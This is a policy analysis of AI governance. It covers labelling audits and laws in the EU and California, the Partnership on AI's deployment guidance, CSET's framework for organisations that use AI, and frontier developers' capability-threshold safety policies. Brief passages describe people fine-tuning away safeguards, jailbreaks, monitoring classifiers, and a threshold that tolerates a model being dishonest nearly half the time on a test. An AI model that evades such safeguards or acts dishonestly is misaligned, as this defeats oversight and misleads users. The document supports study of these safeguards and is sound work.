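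In the first audit, Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and that TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool. By the second audit, which Indicator described in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, every platform except Instagram had improved.

Much of the remaining failure came from poor coordination, which the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, describes in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. Meta's generator writes its AI flag in an older metadata field, while OpenAI and Google put theirs inside a C2PA record, using different versions of the standard. LinkedIn read C2PA records but not the older field, so it detected everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both formats but could not interpret Google's records. Instagram apparently read only the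 older field. The IPTC recommends that every generator write both. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all support the Partnership's framework, and such a group should be able to solve this sort of problem.

These were easy tests, since the content came from well-known tools that mostly mark their output. A scammer can choose a tool that doesn't mark its output. TikTok says it has labelled more than 3 billion videos, but nobody can calculate a success rate from that without knowing how many AI videos it hosts.

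### Labelling laws in Europe and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide AI generators must put machine-readable marks in their output. Businesses and professionals who use AI must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has properly reviewed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*). Generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks (Loyens & Loeff, 2026, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*).

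The law doesn't require a label on everything AI makes. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* says cartoonish or obviously artificial images are unlikely to count as deepfakes. About 190 organisations, including Google, have signed a voluntary code on how to comply with the law, but signing it doesn't conclusively prove that they comply.

California's AI Transparency Act, which also took effect in August, requires hidden marks that identify the provider, the AI system and the time of creation. An amendment on 30 September extended the duty to small providers and dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The amendment's sponsor, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels lead people to assume that unlabelled content is real. The California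 Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is still the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from.

The duties most relevant to the failures in the tests start on 1 January 2027. Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users must then detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show it to users and, where technically feasible, not knowingly remove it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). If a court counted one violation a day, a platform that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which Meta or Google could easily afford. Platforms may still comply, because few large companies want to lose a public case against the state's attorney general.

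### Why the existing labels exist

The Partnership can claim some influence on TikTok, which described in its case study what it took from the framework. TikTok (2025) announced that it had become a sponsor of the Partnership, but this was after the case study. The Partnership has a weaker claim to have influenced the underlying technology. Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC were among six companies that began developing Content Credentials in 2021, and the framework cites the C2PA standard as an example. The framework came too late to have prompted the standard, though the Partnership had been working on synthetic media since 2019 and its earlier discussions may have helped.

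There is little sign that the laws copied the Partnership's rules either. California's original act distinguished "latent" from "manifest" disclosures. The Partnership makes the same distinction in different words, but lawmakers could easily have thought of it themselves. The chairs of the European group that drafted the code's marking rules credited California's law, according to EIN Presswire's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

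The C2PA coalition has had much more influence on the form of the labels than on whether anyone sees them. Google, Meta and Microsoft sit on its steering committee, yet their platforms removed the credentials from the reporters' video.

Elections probably explain some of the timing. OpenAI announced Content Credentials for DALL·E in a post about the 2024 elections. Meta, LinkedIn and Google also made public promises about AI labels that year, and in May TikTok became the first video platform to use the credentials, according to Fortune (2024). But the companies also improved their labelling in 2026, which suggests that elections were not the only reason.

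Law is the best single explanation, although the evidence is circumstantial. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes a "grand bargain" in which regulators leave companies fairly free to offer general-purpose AI tools and the companies invest in transparency. The EU and California both passed their main labelling rules in 2024, the year of the promises. The platforms improved between October 2025 and March 2026, after California enacted the platform duties but before any of these rules applied. Embarrassment over the first audit could also have caused that improvement. YouTube began labelling AI-made music in October 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*), less than three months before its new duties in California begin.

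The Partnership has never claimed that its framework could replace regulation. After the first audit, Claire Leibowicz, the Partnership's director of AI, trust and society, told Indicator that the results proved the need for "rigorous verification". The Partnership had chosen not to provide this when it launched the framework.

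## The Partnership on AI's guidance for releasing foundation models

In October 2023, eight months after its synthetic media framework, the Partnership on AI released *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for public comment. The Guidance has 22 guidelines for companies that train foundation models. A developer enters on the website how capable its model is and how it will release the model, and the website returns a matching list of practices.

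### Capability tiers and release types

The form has three capability tiers. The lowest covers specialised models with narrow uses, such as generating music. The middle tier covers advanced models, including chatbots, image generators and scientific models that could do serious harm if misused. The top tier, "paradigm-shifting or frontier", covers models that go well beyond the current state of the art.

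The guidance defines "frontier" more narrowly than usual. It lists GPT-4, probably the most capable public model of its day, in the middle tier and names no product as an example of the top tier. But a model can also reach the top tier in other ways, such as by acting in the real world instead of only supplying information. Leading chatbots can now run code and operate a web browser, so they would all qualify on that criterion. The guidance advises developers who are unsure to choose the higher tier.

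There are four release types:

- Open access means that anyone can get the model weights.
- Restricted access means that people use the model through the company's website or an interface for software developers, so the company can watch for misuse and cut users off.
- Closed development means that only staff and a few outside testers can use the model.
- A research release shows off a technique or an early model that would need a lot more work before anyone could sell it.

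Most guidelines come with "baseline" practices, the suggested minimum, and "recommended" practices that go further. For example, the baseline security practices for a frontier model include hiring or assigning people to try to break in, and the recommended ones include a public reward scheme for finding flaws. A developer that makes a major update, such as adding video to a text model, should go through its list again.

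### The lists for a closed and an open model

Suppose that Corvid, the imaginary developer, has trained a frontier model that only its staff use and a less capable chatbot whose weights it plans to publish. The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) gives quite different checklists for the two models, both expanded in 2024.

| | Frontier model, closed development | Advanced model, open access |
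|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 guidelines | 15 measures |
| Who should act | Corvid | Corvid, and the companies that adapt, host or build on the model |
| Before release | Look for new kinds of risk, start small and test as the model grows, secure it, set up risk management, evaluate it, and have insiders and outsiders attack it to find flaws | Filter the training data, evaluate the model, restrict access at first, build in safeguards that are hard to remove, and publish a licence that bans harmful uses |
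| After release | Nothing | Monitor misuse, take incident reports, penalise violations, plan for withdrawing the model, and report on its use |
| Effects on society | Pay data workers above the local living wage, and measure environmental impact | No separate measures |
| Minimum practices marked | Yes | No |

The full set of 22 guidelines applies only when a company offers a frontier model through restricted access. If Corvid started selling access to its internal model, 14 more guidelines would apply, including evaluation by outside researchers, incident reporting, and criteria for restricting, suspending or retiring the model. The Partnership generally asks for more as a model becomes more widely available, but it wants frontier developers to delay open release until they have shown that their safeguards are adequate.

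The closed list has no guideline on monitoring a model in use, which is a serious gap because the Partnership describes the list as covering models that a company builds into its products without releasing them publicly. Corvid could follow the list and have its staff rely on the model for a year without anyone monitoring what it did. Under the list, Corvid should also report its test results in line with the guideline on public reporting, but the list doesn't include that guideline.

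The restricted-access list also contains one of the most demanding ideas in the Guidance, that a developer should write a "pre-systems card" before research begins, setting out its plans for training data, testing and safety. But the website tells developers with phased rollouts to select their current stage, and a model at the closed stage doesn't need a card. A developer that followed this instruction would first learn of the card after research had begun, when it was too late to write one.

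The list for open models is longer because a company loses most of its control once it publishes the weights. People can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and remove its safeguards in the process. The Partnership on AI therefore suggests that, before release, developers themselves fine-tune the model to behave as badly as possible.

The list acknowledges that some of its measures can do little. A licence is hard to enforce against someone who has copied the model, and it may push users towards models with fewer restrictions. After release, the original developer can't shut down the systems that others have built. In 2024 nobody could reliably watermark text, and research on models that break when someone tampers with their safeguards was still at an early stage.

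### What public comment changed

The first version was for the companies that train models. The comment period closed in January 2024, and many commenters asked for more attention to the other parties involved, especially with open models. The Partnership responded that July with a separate document on open models, then added its contents to the checklists.

The document covers the different organisations that handle a model, from training to use in a product. For example, Meta trains Llama and publishes the weights, and a research group called LMSYS fine-tunes Llama into a chatbot named Vicuna. A hosting service such as Hugging Face makes models like these available to download, and an application developer may build one into a product for patients or bank customers. The document now names the organisation that should lead each of the 15 measures, and for many it names a second that should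 help.

Under the guidance, adapters should try to preserve the safeguards they inherit. Application developers should add filters suited to their product and watch how customers use it, which is much easier for them than for Meta. Hosting services should handle complaints, check that a model's documentation is adequate, and remove or hide models that break their rules. They have more power over people who upload models than over people who download them, because uploading requires an account.

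The 2024 text is more realistic than the old version. It correctly treats hard-to-remove safety features as a research problem, while the website's minimum practices for specialised open models still include them, "if applicable".

But the revision also weakened the Guidance. The checklist for open models sets no baseline, and much of it concerns what developers "can" or "could" do. It leaves out environmental impact, although training a model uses the same amount of electricity whether or not the company publishes the weights. Spreading responsibility across several companies also makes it easier for each to blame another. When the Partnership later held discussions on documenting the effects of AI, participants repeatedly raised what its staff called "finger-pointing".

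### Who drafted it and who follows it

Most of the leading American developers helped write the Guidance. The working group included staff from Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, alongside researchers from organizations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to the Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility*, a steering committee formed in December 2022 guided the work, with members from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta and the American Civil Liberties Union. More than 40 institutions took part in some way.

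Contributing to the guidance did not commit companies to follow it, and the Partnership states that the text doesn't represent the views of the contributors or their employers. Executives at Meta, Microsoft, Google and IBM praised it publicly, but this wasn't a commitment either. By contrast, the Partnership's synthetic media framework has named supporters who agree to report on their work every year.

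The Guidance's website lists its drafters and quotes its supporters, but it doesn't point to any company policy or system card that cites the text, though some may cite it. Companies were already testing models and publishing system cards before October 2023, so a document that a company called a "pre-systems card" would be better evidence of the Guidance's influence than a citation.

The open releases of companies that helped draft the Guidance are mixed evidence of its adoption. Meta's head of AI research, Joelle Pineau, who was also vice-chair of the Partnership's board, called the Guidance one of the most comprehensive frameworks for releasing models openly. The Guidance calls for developers to publish how they tested a model, what they found and what the tests missed. But in 2025 Meta released its flagship open model, Llama 4, without a technical report, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency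 in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The missing report hardly suggests enthusiasm for the Guidance, but it doesn't prove that Meta ignored the advice, because a company can publish this information elsewhere.

IBM, which also helped with the drafting and releases open models, disclosed far more than Meta. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they disclose, gave IBM 95 out of 100 and Meta 31. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which release open models but had no named member in the working group, scored about the same as Meta, at 32 and 26. The average for all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the 2025 edition also changed the questions and added companies.

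### What providers disclose after release

The Partnership has studied one part of the Guidance in detail, namely what companies reveal about a model's effects once people are using it. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, published in 2025, divided this into four practices:

1. Share information on how people use the model.
2. Support and share research on its effects on society, such as on jobs, the environment and synthetic content.
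3. Report incidents and disclose violations of the company's policies.
4. Share feedback from users.

They split these practices into 18 smaller processes and looked for public evidence that 12 providers carried them out. They then asked each provider to correct the results and add anything missing. OpenAI, Mistral, Stability AI and Inflection did not reply. The ratings below are for November 2024. One process, surveying users, has no rating because it doesn't mainly depend on the providers.

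| Rating | Providers with the process | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7 to 12 | Explained how to give feedback; disclosed resources for research on social effects |
| Medium | 4 to 6 | Monitored for incidents; monitored for policy violations; disclosed outside researchers' access; summarised user feedback |
| Low | 1 to 3, or only partly in place | Published usage statistics; described applications built on the model; reported on labour, environmental and synthetic content effects; summarised incidents and violations; explained how they follow up on feedback; rewarded people for giving it |
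| None | 0 | Built tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders; tracked watermarks or other identifiers; systematically reported incidents to a third party |

Several companies monitored for misuse, but few published even a summary of what they found. Pratt and Tanjaya saw significant progress only on practices that companies had a business reason to adopt, such as gathering feedback they could use to train models. They also found little adoption of the practices recommended for open models, but the Partnership had published those recommendations only four months earlier.

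*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which drew on interviews about company disclosures, similarly found that companies often give such disclosures low priority unless they help to sell a product or satisfy a regulator. It also found that the companies' own reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time.

The Partnership repeated its study in April 2026. Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, lists 13 providers and 19 processes. Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek were new to the sample, and Inflection and the research project BigCode were no longer in it. Pratt and Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 documents and concluded that several leading organisations were working out what to share and how, while the rest often lagged behind.

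The ratings support this conclusion only in part. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) rates the leaders' progress as "significant" on sharing usage information and "moderate" on the other three practices. The remaining providers matched the leaders on research and user feedback but made only "limited" progress on incidents. The summary rates their progress on usage as "limited" in one place and "moderate" in another. These ratings also measure a year's progress, so a company that started with almost nothing could do well and still disclose very little.

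The public learned more about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. Anthropic had set an early example by publishing analyses of how people use Claude without exposing individual conversations. Providers also report the child sexual abuse material they find. But nobody outside the companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are, or how often AI causes serious incidents. Providers have also published no research on the abuse of workers in their supply chains, even though the short list of guidelines for closed models includes decent treatment of data workers.

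The 2025 ratings measure whether a provider had a process, not how well it worked, so a company that caught one violation in a hundred could score the same as one that caught nearly all of them. Neither study covers the guidelines on testing, security or outside evaluation before release, so there is no overall measure of compliance with the Guidance. Both studies also rely heavily on public documents, while companies increasingly give information to governments in private. Above all, publishing a usage report doesn't show that a company changed its model in response.

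The Partnership on AI's chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said in July 2026 that the responsible AI field "does not lack principles" but lacks proof. The Partnership announced a Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will record what they have done and what resulted, and an annual report that will assess those records. The hub will open to the public in spring 2027. Its value will depend on how rigorously anyone checks the entries, since companies have an incentive to record their successes.

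### Whether the Guidance sets a floor

Drafting the guidance by consensus with the largest developers probably limited how far it could go beyond what they already do. Much of the baseline consists of having "processes" and "structures", which any large company can claim to have. The Partnership presented the project as a chance for developers to share their emerging internal practices. The open checklist uses Meta's existing safety tools as an example of what developers should offer. It links to comments that Meta and GitHub sent to a US government consultation, but also to comments from Mozilla and from researchers at Stanford and Berkeley.

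Some of the guidance, however, went beyond what companies were already doing. In 2023 the Partnership called for developers to report serious incidents to regulators and partners, and to contribute data to shared incident records where they could. A year later, none of the 12 providers was systematically reporting incidents to a third party. The pre-systems card also went beyond ordinary practice, and the Partnership acknowledged that norms for such disclosures were still emerging.

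Defenders can reply that the guidance would be useful even if it only matched current practice. If the best developers test their models carefully and others don't, a written list of what the best ones do gives the others a minimum to meet. A small company could save months by copying the list, and a customer could ask a supplier which of the practices it follows.

This is a good argument for writing the Guidance, but there is little evidence that the Guidance has worked. A minimum standard has to be clear enough for someone to notice when a company falls below it, and the open checklist doesn't identify one. The standard also has to reach the companies that are behind. The working group's named members included nobody from Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba, and providers outside the leading group made the least progress on reporting incidents, where a minimum standard would have helped the most.

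The Guidance may do more good as a source for regulators, who can make its suggested minimum mandatory. The Partnership says it wants the text to inform rules such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Such rules would help with companies that have no commercial reason to disclose anything, since a voluntary list has so far had little effect on them.

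## CSET's combined framework for organisations that use AI

The Partnership on AI wrote its Guidance mainly for companies that train models. Far more organisations only use AI, and the advice for them is spread across dozens of overlapping documents. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), published in September 2025 by CSET, the Georgetown think tank, condenses more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports into a single framework.

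### Too many guides

A follow-up by Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, lists five problems with the existing guidance: (1) there is too much of it, (2) it comes from many sources, which overlap and sometimes conflict, (3) it is often hard to read, (4) it sets goals without explaining how to reach them, and (5) it tends to give everyone the same advice, whatever they use AI for. The original framework deals with the first three problems and the follow-up with the fourth. CSET has left the fifth for later work.

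The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, compared several frameworks and concluded that they complement each other, since some set broad aims while others help an organisation manage risks, test systems or get certified. That may be true for a bank with a team for each job, but a firm with 30 employees can't spare anyone to read them all. CSET's complaint about the variety of frameworks is therefore stronger for small organisations.

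Six months before CSET's framework, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) proposed a combined set of controls for businesses in *The Unified Control Framework*. They work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they also blamed fragmented guidance for raising the cost of using AI responsibly.

### How 7,741 recommendations became 258

CSET's process went roughly like this:

1. The researchers collected 52 documents from international bodies, government agencies, standards bodies, industry associations, universities and think tanks.
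2. They identified 7,741 separate recommendations in them, about 149 per document.
3. They used a mix of quantitative and qualitative methods to bring similar recommendations together and condense them. This left 258, or one for every 30 they started with.
4. They sorted the 258 into 34 topics and five broad areas.
5. They gave each recommendation an "AI score", which indicates how much of it came from guidance written specifically for AI.

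Suppose, for example, that one guide recommends that a company list its software, another that it record which AI models it runs, and a third that it keep track of its datasets. A merged recommendation might be to keep an up-to-date inventory of all three. The company would then have one task instead of three, but it may lose a useful detail, such as how often one of the guides recommended checking the list.

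According to CSET's executive summary, an organisation would need seven or more existing frameworks, with over 900 recommendations between them, to cover the same ground as the combined framework.

A weakness of the method is that it measures agreement among guides. CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Harmonizing AI Guidance”* suggests using the framework to prioritise the practices that stood out most across the documents. But people who write guides borrow from other guides, so 20 documents that recommend the same practice may not be 20 independent opinions. A practice can also become popular without anyone having shown that it prevents harm.

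Merging frameworks also handles overlapping advice better than conflicting advice. Under security guidance, companies should keep detailed logs to investigate incidents, while under privacy guidance they should hold as little personal data as possible. A combined framework can include both, but the company still has to decide how long to keep its logs.

### The five areas, and what one of them asks of a small firm

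| Area | Topics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 8 | Strategy, risk management, suppliers, staff training, audits |
| Safety | 10 | Testing, fairness, effects on society, human oversight, model safeguards |
| Security | 10 | Access control, networks, software flaws, physical security |
| Privacy | 2 | Running a privacy programme, handling personal information |
| Detection and response | 4 | Logging, monitoring, incident response, recovery |

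Suppose that Larkfield, an imaginary accounting firm with 30 staff, buys a chatbot that answers clients' questions and can look up their files. The follow-up guide has 31 steps on monitoring AI systems and responding to incidents. For Larkfield, the main ones would come to something like this:

- Decide in advance what counts as an incident, such as the chatbot showing one client another client's tax return, and rank incidents by severity and urgency.
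- Log who uses the chatbot and which files it opens, work out what normal use looks like, and look for departures from it.
- Check questions and answers for attempts to get around the safeguards, including attempts spread over several conversations or accounts.
- Choose a response team, teach it about AI incidents, and always have someone on call.
- Make sure that staff can shut the chatbot down quickly and take over its work.
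- After an incident, find the cause, notify clients where the law requires it, check the backups before restoring anything, and fix the safeguards that failed.

All of this is sensible, but it is a lot of work for 30 people. The guide divides it among 19 teams, each with its own chief officer, whereas Larkfield might have an office manager and an IT contractor who works one day a week.

CSET admits in *What Do AI Standards Mean for Small and Medium Enterprises* that its approach "likely remains burdensome" for small organisations. It gives them a much shorter list of priorities: controlling their data, protecting their infrastructure and testing the model. Larkfield would read the chatbot's terms of service to learn what the provider does with client files. It would keep the chatbot separate from its other systems and give it access only to the files it needs. It would test the chatbot with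 realistic questions before any client could use it. CSET also advises starting with a small pilot and making an existing manager responsible. If a firm finds it isn't ready for AI, CSET considers waiting a good decision.

That page is probably more useful to Larkfield than the full framework. It also shows that the original project was far from solving the problem for the organisations least able to sort through guidance themselves.

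### From recommendations to steps

The follow-up report, published in April 2026, turns the framework's recommendations into tasks. It splits each recommendation into pairs of an action and its object. For example, the first half of recommendation IT.1 reads: "Articulate the organization's mission and develop a strategy to achieve its objectives." The second half asks the organisation to align its IT projects and systems with its goals. The four resulting pairs are "articulate mission", "develop strategy", "align IT initiatives" and "align systems".

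The whole framework produced 814 pairs. Crichton and colleagues grouped similar pairs into 232 steps for the guide, although their conclusion gives the number as 238. They arranged the steps by stage, from a first self-assessment through planning, building or buying, deployment and operation to a final review. Within each stage, they sorted the steps by the part of the organisation involved, such as its workforce, its data or the model.

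Each step lists a team likely to be responsible, a few detailed recommendations, links to further reading, and the codes of the original recommendations it serves. Someone starting from IT.1 would find a step on defining objectives, which belongs to the organisation's leadership. Its recommendations are to write a mission statement, take account of what stakeholders need, set goals with a standard management tool, and then decide what the organisation wants from AI, with links to material on how to do each.

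This makes the framework much easier to act on but also much longer, with 817 detailed recommendations and 1,225 outside resources. Organisations that came to CSET because they had too much to read may still find it too long. Nobody has to read the guide from start to finish, though. A human resources manager can go straight to the steps on staff, and a privacy officer to those on data.

The resources range from government security manuals and academic papers to a company's blog post on evaluating office procedures. They explain how to carry out a practice, and CSET states that they are not meant as evidence that the practice works.

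They will also go out of date. The researchers stopped collecting material in late 2025 and describe the guide as a snapshot. CSET's advice that small firms treat AI-written code as a rapid prototype that isn't ready for real use was reasonable when coding models were weaker, but it already looks too cautious as a general rule.

### How much of it is about AI

Much of the framework is ordinary management and security practice, as Crichton and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that AI models "are, at their core, software systems" and that organisations should reuse their existing processes wherever they can. The 24 topics outside the safety area, such as network security and staff training, could all appear in a guide for a company that has never used AI.

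About a dozen of the 47 detailed entries in the follow-up's section on responding to incidents deal specifically with AI. These include restoring a corrupted model, adding AI expertise to the response team, and designing the system to return to a safe state when it fails. The rest is the usual advice about on-call rotas, backups and telling customers what happened. The share of AI-specific entries is higher in the steps that concern the model itself, such as monitoring whether its performance drifts over time. CSET expects these steps to be the newest part for most organisations.

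This is a reasonable way to build the framework. If Larkfield's chatbot leaks a tax return because it could open every file in the firm, the underlying mistake is poor access control, which security staff have warned about for decades. A firm with good security will also have done much of the work already.

But it makes adoption hard to interpret. An organisation could follow most of the 258 recommendations because it has a competent IT department, without having thought about AI. Anyone assessing whether it uses AI safely would have to look at the AI-specific recommendations separately, and the AI scores could help with that.

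### The comparison with NIST's framework

The obvious alternative is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023. It is also voluntary, and is for anyone who wants to develop AI products and services responsibly. Its four functions are "govern" (setting responsibilities and policies), "map" (working out where a system will be used and what could go wrong), "measure" (assessing those risks) and "manage" (acting on them).

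NIST's framework doesn't give specific technical instructions, as Bradley's *Global AI Governance* (2025) points out. A separate Playbook suggests ways to carry it out. Crichton and colleagues say the Playbook starts to connect principles to practice, but think it and similar guides each cover only part of the subject.

In July 2024, NIST released voluntary guidelines on the risks of generative AI, including false outputs and leaks of private data (Miller, 2024, *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). A later NIST draft on cybersecurity extends familiar security work to AI, according to the National Law Review. In it, NIST asks organisations to keep inventories of their models, AI agents and datasets, and to check the origin of training data as carefully as they check software. This is close to CSET's view that AI safety in an ordinary organisation should build on its existing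 security practices.

The main difference is that NIST's framework starts with an AI system and the risks it creates, while CSET's starts with everything an organisation does to manage its technology and adds AI to that. A company with an experienced security department may therefore need little beyond NIST's framework. A company building its policies from nothing would get more from CSET's, if it had the staff to use it.

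NIST also has the advantage of being a government agency whose standards many companies already know, so a supplier can tell a customer that it follows NIST's framework and expect to be understood. CSET's framework doesn't have that recognition yet.

### Whether anyone uses it

No company, government agency or standards body appears to have announced that it has adopted CSET's framework, so it has no known case of even endorsement, the lowest level of adoption. This is fairly weak evidence that nobody uses it, because the framework is only 15 months old, businesses rarely announce which manuals their IT departments use, and an agency may have cited it in a technical document that attracted no attention.

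Any influence the CSET framework has had would be unusually hard to detect, because CSET built it from other people's recommendations. A company that follows one of those recommendations could have found it in any of several older documents.

US federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026, of which 445 were high-impact, according to Felt and Pan (2026), in *Governance of AI*. The agencies must also appoint chief AI officers, a post that CSET's follow-up suggests organisations consider creating. But the White House budget office ordered the appointments in April 2025, five months before CSET published its framework, so they don't show that agencies have adopted it.

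Better evidence would be a company policy that used CSET's codes, such as IT.1, or its 34 topics, a customer contract that included the framework, or an auditor's checklist based on it. Evidence of a change in practice would be harder to get. For example, Larkfield's records would have to show that it had never practised shutting down its chatbot before adopting the guide and did so every few months afterwards.

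Surveys often lack this kind of detail. CSET cites a 2024 report by Microsoft and LinkedIn, which found that 75% of employees used AI at work and that 78% of this use was without explicit clearance or guidance from their employer, rising to 80% in small and medium-sized companies. The numbers are two years old, and Microsoft sells AI tools and benefits from the impression that everyone already uses them. They also don't separate employers with no policy from employers whose staff ignored one.

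Those two situations can end the same way for a company's clients. Larkfield might have an excellent policy against putting client data into outside AI tools, and an accountant might still paste a tax return into a free chatbot. Larkfield could truthfully answer yes to a survey that asked only whether it had an AI policy. The survey would be more informative if it included questions about when the firm last checked which AI tools its staff were using, and what it did about the ones it found.

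## Capability thresholds: from METR's proposal to company safety policies

An organisation that only uses AI can adopt much of CSET's framework through ordinary good management. A company that trains frontier models also has to decide when a model is too dangerous to release, or even to keep training. In September 2023 METR proposed a rule for this decision. Developers would test their models for particular dangerous abilities, and if a model passed a threshold, they would have to put certain safeguards in place or pause.

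### METR's proposal

METR called a plan of this kind a responsible scaling policy, where "scaling" means making AI systems more capable. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer should settle five questions in advance:

- Which test results would mean that a model is too dangerous for the company's current safeguards?
- Which safeguards does the company need to prevent a catastrophe?
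- How will it test models early enough to catch warning signs?
- Will it pause if a model passes the limit and it can't improve the safeguards quickly?
- How can outsiders tell whether it keeps these promises, and what stops it from changing them hastily or in secret?

METR hoped the idea would appeal both to people who want to halt AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry, because if the tests worked, development would pause only when a danger appeared. But METR admitted that the science of such tests was very new, and that the tests might miss early signs of danger or constantly raise false alarms.

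METR didn't expect voluntary policies to be enough. It saw them partly as practice for regulation, because companies can try out tests and safeguards faster than a legislature can write them into law. In October 2023 it edited its page on the policies after some readers worried that it was presenting them as a good substitute for regulation.

For some dangers, no adequate safeguards exist. METR suggested that if a model could bring about human extinction, a company might commit to pausing indefinitely, until safety research had caught up.

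METR proposed an exception that would let a developer continue if it believed that progress by less careful rivals was unacceptably dangerous and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

### A biological threshold, from test to safeguard

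Suppose that Corvid, the imaginary developer, copies the rules Anthropic had in 2025, many of which appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). For biological weapons, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Corvid defines the threshold. A model passes it if the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a biological weapon and use it.
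2. It picks the models that need full testing. These are models that do much better on automated tests than the last one it fully assessed, or models that have gained six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements.
3. It tests a version without the usual safety training, since a thief or a clever user might get around that training. The testers give the model the tools, extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. They may also compare novices who have the model's help with novices who don't.
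4. If Corvid can't be confident that the model falls well below the threshold, it moves to stronger safeguards.
5. Before release, it builds several layers of defence against misuse, and hires people to attack them. They have to show that realistic attackers would be "highly unlikely" to get consistent, seriously dangerous help.
6. It protects the model weights against theft, for which RAND's security levels provide a scale.
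7. If the safeguards aren't ready, Corvid may use a quicker substitute that protects equally well, such as blocking the model's answers on the subject. If no substitute works, it withdraws the model from use, or deletes the weights if it can't keep them safe from thieves. It also stops training models of equal or greater ability until its security is good enough.

In October 2024, Anthropic used the public log of its policy to describe its planned defences for the fifth step (Anthropic, 2026). It would vet users with a good reason to need looser safeguards. Classifiers, AI models trained to recognise certain content, would check questions and answers as they appeared and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic would also run slower, more thorough monitoring afterwards and respond rapidly to new jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

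The fourth step has proved the hardest. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either, because making a weapon involves a lot of laboratory work that the tests can't measure. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

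Companies also set different thresholds. At OpenAI, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help with creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether the model would add to the expected harm from attackers with low to medium resources. xAI requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This numerical limit is much easier to check, but it measures how often the model refuses, not how much it knows. xAI's limit for dishonesty is even less reassuring, since a model can meet it while being dishonest just under half the time on the MASK test.

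### From one company to twelve

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its page. Despite the order of publication, the two very likely developed together, because METR had already been consulting with several parties on such policies, and Anthropic's version had the same name and if-then structure. Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked for helping to frame its page, later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy.

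OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic counts both as successes for its own policy and says they came "within a few months" of it, although Google DeepMind's came eight months after.

Governments then took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies agreed to publish policies of this kind. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic. Williams and Freund gave the same number in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* in March 2026. At least eight of the 20 companies had therefore not kept their promise almost two years after the summit.

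The 12 published policies differ in what they include. All of them describe safeguards for released models, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine. Nine policies included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework mostly covers more ordinary harms, such as malware and illegal discrimination.

Even so, METR's proposal has been more influential than most voluntary frameworks. The company policies share an unusual structure that several companies are unlikely to have invented separately, and laws in California, New York and the EU now require the largest developers to publish something similar. METR deserves some of the credit, although the Seoul summit probably did more to get companies like Naver and G42 to adopt such policies.

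### SaferAI's study of the twelve frameworks

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined this for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave the passage behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

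Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: the safeguards | 21% | 54% |
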